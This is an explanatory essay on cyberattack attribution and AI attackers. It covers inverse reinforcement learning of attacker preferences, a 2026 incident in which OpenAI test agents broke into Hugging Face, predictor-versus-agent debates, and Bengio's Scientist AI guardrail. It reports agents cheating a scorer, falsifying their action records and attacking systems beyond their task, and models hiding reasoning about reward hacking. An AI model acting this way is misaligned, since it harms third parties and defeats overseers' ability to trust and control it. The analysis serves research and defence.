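In February 2018, malware now known as Olympic Destroyer disrupted computer systems during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Parts of it resembled the work of Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, and a header recording which programming tools built the file matched Lazarus's malware exactly. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then found that the rest of the file had been built with newer tools, and concluded that somebody had copied the header from Lazarus's malware. In October 2020, the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

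A forger's mistake can be stronger evidence than the match. Suppose the investigator started from the 43 per cent probability for gang A in the last row of the table, then found a similar mismatch in the tool. If a genuine gang A file would contain such a mismatch with probability 0.01 and a planted copy with probability 0.5, the probability that gang A was responsible falls to about 1.5 per cent. But this doesn't identify the real attacker, and a more careful forger wouldn't have made the mistake.

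A predictive system can do all of these calculations, but it needs a realistic estimate of how common false flags are. Past cases are a biased source for this estimate. If a false flag succeeded, the records list the wrong group as the attacker, and a system trained on them will learn that the planted evidence was reliable.

### Inferring what an attacker values

Attackers can change their tools easily, so investigators would like to recognise them by something more lasting. In *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Shinde and Doshi (2025) try to use preferences, such as how much an attacker cares about covering their tracks. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. Instead of choosing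 from a list of candidate goals, it estimates how much the attacker values each of several features:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a).

Here s is the state of the computer and a is the attacker's action. Each φ is 1 if a feature, such as deleting evidence, is present and 0 if it isn't. Each weight w represents how much the attacker values that feature.

In the Bayesian version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the total reward the attacker can expect after taking it. The number β measures how reliably the attacker chooses the best action, much like b in the planner-based method.

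Suppose an intruder can either delete the traces of an attack or leave at once, and β is 1. For a cautious intruder, deleting is worth 2 and leaving is worth 0, so the chance of deleting is e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. For a hasty intruder, deleting is worth 0 and leaving is worth 1, so the chance of deleting is about 0.27. If both types are equally likely at first and the intruder deletes the traces on two machines, the probability that the intruder is cautious rises to about 0.91.

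Shinde and Doshi applied the method to six attacks from a DARPA programme in which friendly attackers broke into test machines. Their system converts a machine's logs into a graph of how programs, files and network connections affected one another, and matches parts of the graph to eight kinds of action, such as gaining higher privileges or exporting data. The largest graph had 196,502 nodes but contained only 17 of the attacker's actions.

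The system estimates weights for six features: discoverability, attributability, sophistication, impact, evasion and duration. Nobody had recorded the attackers' true preferences, so Shinde and Doshi compared the results of two inverse reinforcement learning methods. The rank correlation between the results, which is 1 when both methods put the features in the same order, was 0.94 for four of the six attacks, and 0.82 and 0.77 for the other two. With only six features, 0.77 could plausibly be due to chance. The estimates also fitted the written accounts of the attacks fairly well. For example, attackers who left their malicious files behind got low weights for evasion.

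However, two methods can agree and still be wrong about what an attacker wanted. In all six attacks, attributability and discoverability were in the group of features with the highest weights, probably because the attackers needed to contact their own servers and download their tools. The model counts contacting a server as attributability and downloading a tool as discoverability, and has no separate feature for the usefulness of either action. Taken literally, the weights mean that every attacker liked leaving evidence and being identifiable, but the attackers probably just accepted those risks.

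Shinde and Doshi suggest that these preferences could help identify known groups, but they didn't test this. They would need several attacks by each group to find out whether its preferences stay the same and differ from those of other groups. Two of their six attacks produced almost identical preferences, so six features may be too few.

### Behaviour that fits several motives

Adding more features would help only up to a point. An intruder who leaves a malicious file behind might not care whether anyone finds it, might have forgotten to delete it, or might have tried to delete it and failed. Shinde and Doshi's model allows for random errors through β, but not for a particular weakness such as forgetfulness, so it would tend to infer that the intruder doesn't value evasion.

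Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) proved that this problem arises more generally in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward and a decision procedure, which may be flawed. Many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. An agent that perfectly maximises a reward R acts just like one that has the opposite reward, −R, and perfectly minimises it. A third agent could have no preferences and act the same way by following a fixed rule.

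These agents behave identically in every situation, so further observation can't distinguish them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that some of these absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fits the behaviour. The observer has to assume something about the agent's reasoning or values that the behaviour doesn't reveal.

Investigators routinely and sensibly make such assumptions, for example that thieves usually want money and don't consistently act against their own interests. The everyday explanations for the abandoned file are also easier to tell apart than Armstrong and Mindermann's extreme cases, because they imply different behaviour in other situations. If the attack software displayed a reminder, a forgetful intruder might delete the file, while an indifferent one probably still wouldn't.

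Two explanations that always lead to the same predictions are equally good for a defender who only wants to predict the next action. Motive matters more when the defender wants to change what the attacker does. For example, better logging might deter the forgetful intruder, who cares about getting caught, but not the indifferent one.

### The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 investigators had to infer the motives of AI attackers. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into some of its internal systems. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks that each require an agent to exploit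 a particular software flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof.

Asking who would benefit from the attack, as investigators often do, could have misled them in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was responsible for the agents but had not asked them to attack Hugging Face. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI described their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Investigators therefore had to identify the agents' purpose separately from OpenAI's.

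Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by stealing the solutions.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe evidence that an attacker's victim wouldn't normally see. The three researchers, from the AI evaluation organisation METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. They agreed that the agents were trying to cheat, but thought that most wanted to understand the scorer, the program that would grade their work, more than they wanted to steal solutions.

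The strongest evidence for this is that, within hours of starting the message board on 8 July, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. The attack on Hugging Face didn't begin in earnest until 11 July, so they weren't attacking it for the flags. A stolen solution could still have shown them how to get a flag in the approved way, but an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible, and many of the agents were already very confident that theirs was one of them.

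The agents kept working because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't included such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had generated. An observer who assumed that the agents knew this would struggle to explain why they attacked anyone. As with the intruder who copies a decoy database, their goal makes sense only given their false belief.

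Wijk and colleagues also had AI systems analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour of recruitment. The AI systems could assign each agent several motives.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
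| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the top two motives, so it is hard to tell from this table alone which mattered more. By the analysis's classification, the main motive was the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents and solutions or other attempts for about 30 per cent. Even these categories overlap, because a record of another attempt might contain a solution or show how the scorer had scored it. Hugging Face could easily have seen agents searching for the same records and inferred a different reason.

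One agent that had coordinated much of the earlier cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the software it had to attack. It seemed to lose interest after other agents found no connection, which suggests it had no separate wish to damage Hugging Face. But its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

### How reliable is the evidence of motive?

An agent's written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, but it gives investigators evidence they would rarely have about a human intruder. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning, even though many wanted to falsify the record of their actions. In at least 96 transcripts, the recorded actions didn't match what the agent had done. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests, but couldn't rule out better-hidden cases.

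The agents themselves had trouble with attribution because anyone could post under any name on the message board. One agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action it hadn't intended. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. A signature could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not who had created the key. The investigators could usually trace a message to its real author because they had the transcripts.

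The percentages for the agents' motives are less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the analysis because the transcripts were too long for people to read. Wijk and colleagues say the model often accepted an attacking agent's point of view uncritically. In one case, an agent had submitted harmful code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked another copy to review the case, it suggested that the first copy might have overstated the problem, partly because other attackers had approved the submission.

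About 5 per cent of the attacking agents were also running on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the researchers couldn't rule out that the model was deliberately misleading them in its analysis. They found no specific case of this. They didn't have time to check the motive classifications in detail. Agents that joined at the busiest hour may also have had different reasons from those that started the attack. OpenAI could redact the report and limited the researchers to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, which makes their conclusions harder for others to check.

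There is good evidence that the agents weren't mainly looking for flags. It is less certain that learning about the scorer mattered twice as much to them as finding solutions or other attempts, because that comparison depends on the classifications that nobody checked closely.

### Evidence that investigators have to seek

Much of attribution is prediction from the available evidence. A system can estimate whether a tool points to gang A, or which motive best explains a transcript, without choosing its answer to bring about some effect. But somebody often has to collect more evidence before the estimate is useful.

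OpenAI at first gave the METR and Redwood researchers about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers pointed out gaps, returned twice and eventually received most of the relevant transcripts. They learned only on their third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was part of an agent's name. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. A better analysis of the original transcripts might have corrected some of their mistakes, but it couldn't have replaced the missing records.

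Some of this collection can follow a fixed rule. For example, ordinary code could request the logs of every server an intruder had touched, regardless of what they were likely to show. But deciding what to look for next is goal-directed, like choosing which server to monitor, so an analyst would have to do it to keep the system purely predictive.

Other questions about motive require experiments. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether agents would have behaved even worse under different circumstances. Investigators can infer a possible answer from the transcripts, but to test it directly they would have to run the agents again under changed conditions. The researchers couldn't do this with the model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it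 and restricted access after the incident. Investigators can almost never repeat a human attack in this way, although they may be able to interview a suspect.

Deciding whether to accuse someone is also separate from estimating who was responsible. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, by Egloff and Smeets, treats when a government should name an attacker as a decision in its own right. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) use game theory to model a victim's choice of whether to blame a suspected attacker. In their model, the best choice depends on what the victim knows, how vulnerable the attacker is, what each side stands to gain or lose, and what each believes about the other. A government that is 95 per cent sure might reasonably stay silent, perhaps to protect an informant. A predictive system can supply that estimate, as long as nobody adjusts it to justify the announcement the government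 wants.

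## Does simulating an attacker turn a language model into one?

To predict an intruder's next move, a defender can paste the intruder's commands into a language model and have it write the next one. If the model keeps going, it will write a whole attack. Ramírez and Geffner's planner also produced attacks, but only for goals that people had entered. A language model has to supply the goal itself, by inferring what sort of person types such commands and continuing as that person would. One worry is that a model that does this well has become an attacker.

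### Simulator and simulacrum

Language models are first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, a model learns to estimate the probability of each possible next token in a vast collection of text. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In 2022, people experimenting with OpenAI's GPT-3 began to call a model used in this way a simulator, and the characters it produces simulacra. They compared the model to the laws of physics, which apply equally to a burglar and a burglar alarm. A model can write a burglar's careful plan and then, if the story so far makes it likely, write that he is caught.

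A chess model trained to imitate a player differs from one trained to win. Suppose a weak player overlooks an easy checkmate seven times in ten. A model trained to predict this player's moves should give the checkmate a probability of only 0.3, even if it could find the move every time. A program trained to win will play it every time. If the rules changed so that checkmate lost the game, training under the new rules would teach the program trained to win to avoid it, but retraining the imitator would change its predictions only if the player's own moves had changed.

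*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to an improvising actor who makes up the character along the way. Its example is a game of 20 questions in which a player tells the chatbot to think of an object. The chatbot keeps its answers consistent with each other without settling on an object, and when the player gives up, it names one that fits them all. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well.

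A simulated intruder's goal can be equally unsettled. Suppose the defender gives a model the log of the payroll break-in and generates 100 continuations. In 70 the intruder copies the payroll records, in 20 the intruder encrypts the disks, and in 10 the intruder logs out. The simulated intruders have different goals, and the model has no preference about which one appears. The counts give the defender a rough estimate of the real intruder's intent, with a 70 per cent probability of theft. The defender didn't have to write a hypothesis set, although the model may still miss a goal that is rare in its training text.

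Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, explains why learning to predict text would lead a model to represent the beliefs and goals of the text's authors. He trained a small neural network on 10,000 short documents from an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of the authors believed one set of statements (A), a third believed another set (B), and the rest believed both sets, including the statements that contradicted each other. Each document listed ten statements its author believed, with no label for the type of author.

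The network learned to write as one author at a time. Of the documents it wrote, 31 per cent were consistent with an A author, 33 per cent with a B author, and 36 per cent only with someone who believed both sets. A simple probe of the network's internal values partway through a document could identify the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's internal state to its average for A documents, it wrote like an A author 89 per cent of the time.

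The network as a whole had no consistent beliefs about the encyclopedia's world, but it could represent an author's beliefs and write text consistent with them. An attack log also records the actions of somebody with particular aims, so a model that predicts such logs well probably represents those aims in some form. Andreas acknowledges that real language models infer such things much less cleanly than his toy network did.

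### Telling a predictor from an agent

A model that plays a thief and a model that wants to steal might write the same commands. To tell them apart, researchers have proposed filling the prompt with examples of the model behaving badly and seeing what it does next. An agent that wants to do well should do well now, whatever it did before. A predictor should infer that it is predicting somebody who behaves badly and continue the bad behavior. For example, if the prompt shows a chess game in which White keeps blundering, a predictor would expect another blunder, while a program trained to win would look for the best move.

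A variant of the test checks whether examples can restrain a model. Suppose small edits to a program are safe, but sweeping ones may break its safety checks. A predictor that has seen only small edits should keep making small edits. An agent trained to make programs run faster would be harder to restrict to small edits.

The first test was proposed as one that anyone could run, but the proposal included no results. In the closest experiment, from 2025, researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of insecure code instead of changing its prompt. The model began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by praising Hitler. The effect was weaker when the examples presented the code as educational. This is roughly what one would expect from a predictor, since insecure code suggests an author who doesn't mind causing harm, and teaching is an innocent reason to write it.

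The prompt test would not be conclusive either way, because a predictor might forecast that the character will reform, and an agent might treat the bad examples as instructions.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists many other possible signs of agency, such as wanting money or resisting shutdown. One of its tests resembles the causal test for goal-directedness. A researcher tells the model that people will do whatever it predicts, then asks which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. The researcher then asks again, but says that people will ignore the answer. If the model favours simple experiments only when told that people will act on its answer, it may be trying to make the future easier to predict.

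A predictor imitating an agent would show many of the same signs as a real agent. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest comparing models with people, because a model that seemed much more agentic than a human would probably not just be imitating one. They also warn that a deceptive model could fake its answers to all of these tests.

### Why simulated experts make mistakes

A model that predicts experts perfectly may still perform badly when somebody acts on its predictions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes two reasons for this. Neither problem goes away with a larger model or more of the same data.

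One problem is that the model treats its own actions as evidence of facts it has never observed, which the paper calls auto-suggestive delusion. For example, a trader who always knows whether a share is about to rise or fall will buy before rises, sell before falls and always make a profit. A model that learns from her trades but can't see what she knew can only buy or sell at random. Once it has bought, it predicts a profit with certainty because all of her purchases made one, but it will lose money half the time.

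A simulated intruder could make the same mistake with a password. If most intruders in the training logs had stolen a password beforehand, their first login would nearly always have worked. A model trained on those logs could then make up a password and continue the attack as though the login had succeeded.

The other problem, predictor-policy incoherence, is that the model chooses its current move as if someone less capable would make the later ones. Douglas and colleagues illustrate it with a card game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best strategy. Choosing a heart in the first round wins half the time, whatever the player chooses later, and every other sequence loses.

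Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. A random player starts with a diamond and wins with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and starts with a heart and wins with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Only one in three winners therefore started with a diamond, so a model asked to play like a winner will start with a heart two thirds of the time. This is a mistake, because its first move reflects how badly random players would have continued, even though the model itself would play the other two without fail after a first diamond.

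The same problem could affect an attack that needs several good steps in a row. A model trained on mostly clumsy intruders would tend to choose a quick theft over a slower one it could have completed.

Both predictions are sound when they are about someone else. If the trader buys, she will make a profit, and most of the random players who won did start with a heart. Errors arise when the model's own choices replace theirs. A defender who gives the model a real intruder's commands and asks it to predict what comes next therefore avoids much of this problem, because those commands are evidence of what the intruder knows.

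### Learning from its own attempts

Both problems shrink when the model trains on its own attempts. Suppose the model plays the card game many times, then learns to predict the moves from only the games it won. Each round of this retraining doubles the odds that its first card is a diamond.

| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model asked to play like a winner | 1/3 | 2/3 |
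| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this procedure leads to an optimal strategy in any game with finitely many states, actions and rounds and a simple win or loss at the end, provided that the model starts with some chance of making every move. They also tried it on noughts and crosses. They trained a small model on all 255,168 possible games, asked it to play like a winner against a random opponent, and retrained it on 10,000 of its own games at a time. With a win worth 1 and a draw worth half, its average score when it moved first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after one round of retraining and 0.83 after two. That is still poor play against a random opponent, and the paper's measure of incoherence didn't fall steadily. (The theorem promises that it will disappear only in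 the limit.)

To study auto-suggestive delusion, Douglas and colleagues used a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings for ten switches stayed the same in every game, while those for the other five changed. The model learned from experts who knew the whole code, so it came to predict success after its own guesses too. Retraining it on its own attempts, with failures marked as failures, reduced a measure of the gap between its predictions and the truth from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, because it still had no way to determine the five settings that changed.

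The repair in the padlock game mainly taught the model what its own actions lead to, which made it a more accurate predictor. In the card game, the retraining kept moves from winning games. The model was still learning to predict the next move, but its outputs were now selected for their effects. By the causal test, the model and its training together had become a goal-directed agent, even though no one had given the model a new objective.

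Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers could leave these faults in place to limit what a model can do. A defender might well prefer an attack simulator that would be an ineffective attacker if someone stole it. But companies routinely train language models on the models' own outputs to turn pretrained models into useful assistants.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning after pretraining rewards a model for outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. Shanahan and colleagues limited their account to models without this training, which they thought might start to break down the distinction between simulator and simulacrum. They also cited earlier findings that some training on human feedback made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation.

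Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether a model trained in this way is still a predictor. One reason to think so is that developers often add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model's predictions. Under that penalty, the best possible policy gives each output x a probability

π(x) ∝ p(x) exp(r(x)/β),

where p(x) is its probability under the pretrained model, r(x) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reward serving as evidence about which character the model should play.

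But a model can fit this description and still choose outputs for their effects, like the alerting program whose training favoured exaggeration. Suppose its pretrained version writes a cautious alert with probability 0.9 and an exaggerated one with probability 0.1, exaggerated alerts earn 3 points more, and β is 1. After training, it writes an exaggerated alert with probability 0.1e³ / (0.1e³ + 0.9), or about 0.69. Even if we describe the trained model as simulating an alarmist, training selected the alarmist because of how staff react.

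A small amount of reinforcement learning may only make a model play some characters more often. Some supporters of the simulator view expect much more reinforcement learning to produce an agent that uses the simulator as a source of knowledge. In chess, such an agent might begin by copying the move a simulated grandmaster would make. It would then learn where the grandmaster tends to go wrong, and eventually rely on the simulation only for knowledge of how the game works.

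Recent evidence supports both views. The model that learned from insecure code had already been trained in the usual way to be a helpful assistant, yet it still seemed to pick up a whole character from a narrow set of examples. A 2025 experiment fits the agent view better. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks, and the models sometimes cheated, for instance by making the tests pass without fixing the fault. They often described the cheating openly in their written reasoning. When the researchers also penalised reasoning about cheating, the models continued to cheat but disguised their reasoning. Few people in the training text would have behaved like this, so imitation is a strained explanation, and the reward for passing tests is a simpler one.

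The agents that attacked Hugging Face are harder to classify. Training on graded tasks could easily have led them to focus on the scorer, but a model predicting what a determined contestant with the same false belief would do might have acted the same way.

The simulator view therefore describes pretrained models fairly well, but it is less reliable for models that have had a lot of training that rewards results. A defender who uses a commercial chatbot to simulate attackers can't assume that the characters' goals are the only ones involved.

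### Estimating a step and taking it

Whether a simulated attack does any harm depends largely on what the model is connected to. In the payroll example, 20 of the 100 continuations had the intruder encrypting the disks. If the defender only counts these, the result is a 20 per cent estimate for extortion. If a scaffold instead picks one of the same 100 continuations at random and runs its commands on the company's network, the company has a one in five chance of losing its files.

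Shanahan and colleagues make this point about chatbots that can send email or use a bank account. Someone tricked into sending real money still loses it, even if the chatbot was only playing a part.

Once the commands run, the system also behaves like an agent. If a firewall blocks one route to the payroll database, the model receives the error message and the simulated intruder tries another route. The model, scaffold and tools together adjust their actions based on the results, so the combined system is goal-directed while it runs, even if the model would have simulated a security guard just as readily.

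A defender who only needs the estimate can avoid building such a system. The scaffold can give the model the log and a list of possible next steps, ask for the probability of each, and discard the rest of its output. The model needs no tools, and nothing it writes will run. It can still affect the network if an analyst copies a command it suggests into a live terminal.

Some defenders will want to watch a complete attack to see which weaknesses it exposes. They could run one on an isolated copy of the network with a fake payroll, where the simulated intruder can take real actions. The isolation has to hold against a capable attacker, though, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be taking a test.

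### When the likely attacker is another AI

A model that predicts text may have to predict text written by other AI systems, which Hubinger and colleagues regard as a major danger of relying on predictors. When they had a version of GPT-3.5 write an article about the future of AI, the article ended with a statement that an AI writer had produced it. They expect the problem to grow as AI systems improve, and compare it to chess, where an exceptionally strong game was probably played by exceptional humans in 1990 but almost certainly by a computer in 2022.

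Requests for skilful attacks raise the same problem. Suppose a model assigns a 1 per cent probability to an attacker being an AI system. The defender asks it to continue an attack so skilful that a human attacker would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of managing it and an AI would have a 1 in 2 chance. By Bayes' rule, that probability rises to about 98 per cent, so the model will continue the attack as an AI attacker would.

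Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a model predicting what a manipulative AI would write. If somebody asks for a complete solution to a problem that people are very unlikely to solve soon, the model may treat a deceptive AI as the most likely author and write what that AI would want the reader to believe. The model can be untrustworthy even if it is less capable than the AI it imitates, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that the same is true of a human doing their best to act like a malicious superintelligence.

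A related problem could arise in a long simulated attack, where each step the model generates becomes part of the prompt for the next. If the model concludes that it wrote the text so far, any continuation is a correct prediction, because the model is predicting its own output.

Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies, most of which are meant to raise the probability that the model assigns to a human author. The prompt could describe a world in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make AI chips. But the model may assign some probability to a dangerous AI already existing and having faked the news of the disaster, so no prompt can reduce the probability of an AI author below a certain level. Developers could train only on text from before AI writing was common, but the model would then lack recent information. They could also remove AI-written text from the training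 data, but they would have to catch nearly all of it, and an AI could still persuade people to write text that served its goals. The last remedy is to ask only for things that people could plausibly have produced. Hubinger and colleagues think that careful prompting could be fairly safe within that limit, but they know of no way to extend it to arbitrarily capable systems.

These remedies suit someone who wants useful research from a model better than they suit someone defending a network. AI agents now carry out real attacks, so a defender who steers the model towards human attackers will get worse forecasts. The defender can still ask *about* an AI attacker without asking for text *by* one. If the prompt is the opening of an incident report, and the model infers that the attacker's own AI is writing it, the most likely continuation may be a false account of what the intruder wanted. Asking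 for the probability of each possible next step gives an imagined author much less room to mislead. The defender can also check those probabilities against what the intruders did next, over many incidents.

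## Can a predictor be trained to have no stake in outcomes?

A language model that continues an attack log has to imitate whoever wrote it. A developer could avoid this by training a model to estimate what is true instead of what somebody would write next. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. It is modelled on an idealised theoretical scientist, who explains data but has no preference about how the world turns out. One intended use is as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

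Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the nonprofit LawZero to build the system. The 2025 paper made its case without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) then argued formally that a predictor can forecast what agents will do without choosing its answers to achieve a goal. "Disinterested" here means that the predictor has no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about.

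### One message, three stages

Suppose the intruder logs in with the accounts employee's password and, ten minutes later, uses the account to write to the help desk: "I'm a security tester working for the company. Please ignore the alerts from the payroll server."

The first stage, contextualisation, rewrites raw text as true statements. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements can be stated as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record of what a source said and when. The message becomes "At 02:50, the accounts employee's account sent the help desk a message claiming that the sender was a security tester". This is true even if the sender is a thief. The record should name the account rather than the employee, because the defender doesn't yet know who was typing.

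*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the benefit with a hypothetical flood of web pages saying that the Earth is flat. Ordinary training on these pages would make a model more likely to repeat the claim, whereas training on the rewritten pages would teach it about the people who make the claim.

In the second stage, a predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. Developers train it towards a Bayesian posterior, the result of starting with a broad range of possible explanations of the world and updating their probabilities on the data by Bayes' rule. Staff can ask how likely it is that "the sender is an authorised tester", given the records so far. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for the message. These statements must include the claim itself, and might include that the sender wants staff to look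 away. The predictor assigns probabilities to them and can average over them to reach an answer.

Suppose a thief and a tester were equally likely before the message arrived. A thief would send it with probability 0.2, and a real tester with probability 0.05, because testers usually want to see how staff react to alerts. The message therefore lowers the probability of a tester from 0.5 to 0.2, even though its sender claims to be one.

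In the third stage, a scaffold around the predictor filters its answers before releasing them. The scaffold's guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability p of a specified harm if the scaffold releases the answer, and if it withholds the answer. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a threshold α or more.

An answer that puts the probability of a tester at 20 per cent would probably lead staff to disconnect the server, which makes theft less likely, so the guardrail allows it. Suppose instead that other evidence had raised the probability to 95 per cent. Staff who read that answer would stop investigating, and the chance of a theft might be 5 per cent, compared with 2 per cent if they received no answer and kept investigating. The answer would raise the log-odds of theft by about 0.95, so a guardrail with a threshold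 of 0.5 would withhold it even though it is accurate.

This rule treats silence as the safe option. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis. A break-in may well be one of them, since staff waiting for an answer might leave the server connected.

### Training that ignores consequences

Contextualisation is meant to stop the predictor from picking up goals from human writing, and consequence-invariant training from the results of its own answers. In consequence-invariant training, no update or selection can depend on how the model's deployed outputs affect the world.

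Training may penalise the predictor for giving a theft the wrong probability, but not for causing a theft. Giving an alerting program a higher score whenever staff disconnect a server would break this rule. So would testing several saved versions of a predictor on a live network and keeping the one with the fewest errors, because that version might have reduced its errors by influencing staff. Developers may use what happens after deployment only as ordinary records in the data for a later training run.

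A predictor might still learn to steer events in other ways. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists several, including searching for the answer with the best expected score and economic competition between predictors. If customers keep buying whichever predictor is most accurate, they may reward one that makes the world more predictable, even if its developers followed the rule.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the rule, based on swapping futures that were equally likely beforehand. In one example, a number moves one step left or right each turn, and the released forecast affects which way it goes. Left and right are mirror images. A predictor that respects this symmetry cannot steer the number to +5 from both sides, because it would also have to steer it to −5, but it can steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image.

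The strength of this protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which the paper doesn't analyse. A successful theft and a failed one aren't obviously symmetric, so a defender might have to rely mainly on the simpler rule about training signals. The symmetries also only have to hold for the training process, and a partly trained predictor can break them by making asymmetric errors.

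### Modelling a thief without becoming one

The posterior may contain detailed models of malicious agents, because these help explain what intruders do. But Bayes' rule raises the probability of theft only when theft helps explain the data, and it doesn't favour answers that would help the thief.

When an attacker's AI may have written an incident report, the predictor estimates whether it did and whether the report's claims are true, whereas a language model would continue the text. Bengio and colleagues add that if a hidden malicious agent became the best explanation of the data, an honest posterior would also give a high probability to the harm that agent would cause, making the guardrail more cautious.

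However, a trained network only approximates the posterior. It could contain a hidden process that gives good answers most of the time but false reassurance when it matters. The paper's main theorem concerns how likely training is to produce a dangerous departure from the posterior like this one.

### The safety bound

The theorem starts with a harmful event chosen by the designers. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. The paper sorts all possible predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. At every step of training,

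P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random.
- C_bad limits how many times larger training can make that share within a band.

Suppose that at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and that training makes dangerous predictors at most a thousand times more common within their band. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a million, because this limit applies in every band and therefore to the average across bands. The hard part is showing that the initial fraction of dangerous predictors, multiplied by the increase from training, is small.

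The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In the 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio compared this to Go. If one move in 100 is good and winning takes 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. The 2026 paper gives the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to make 100 errors for each of them. If each error has a probability of 0.01, the probability of making all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

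These figures assume the errors are independent. The paper presents its own figure as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't need independence, but a small R_shell requires something to keep dangerous patterns rare. A single fault can cause many errors at once. For example, a predictor that has learned to trust anything sent from a staff account may misjudge every message a thief sends from one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if a network can vary in harmful ways with little change in its loss.

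Consequence-invariant training gives a reason to expect a small C_bad. Nothing in the training signal points towards dangerous predictors, so training should favour them only by accident. But this doesn't limit how large C_bad could be. If R_shell were 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ and C_bad were 10¹⁹'⁹⁹⁹, the bound would be 0.1. Comparing predictors within a band helps, because it accounts for trained networks fitting the data far better than random ones. But the paper doesn't establish that a trained network otherwise resembles a random one with the same loss.

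The result therefore depends on two assumptions about quantities that nobody can calculate directly. Researchers could show that R_shell isn't small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that it is small.

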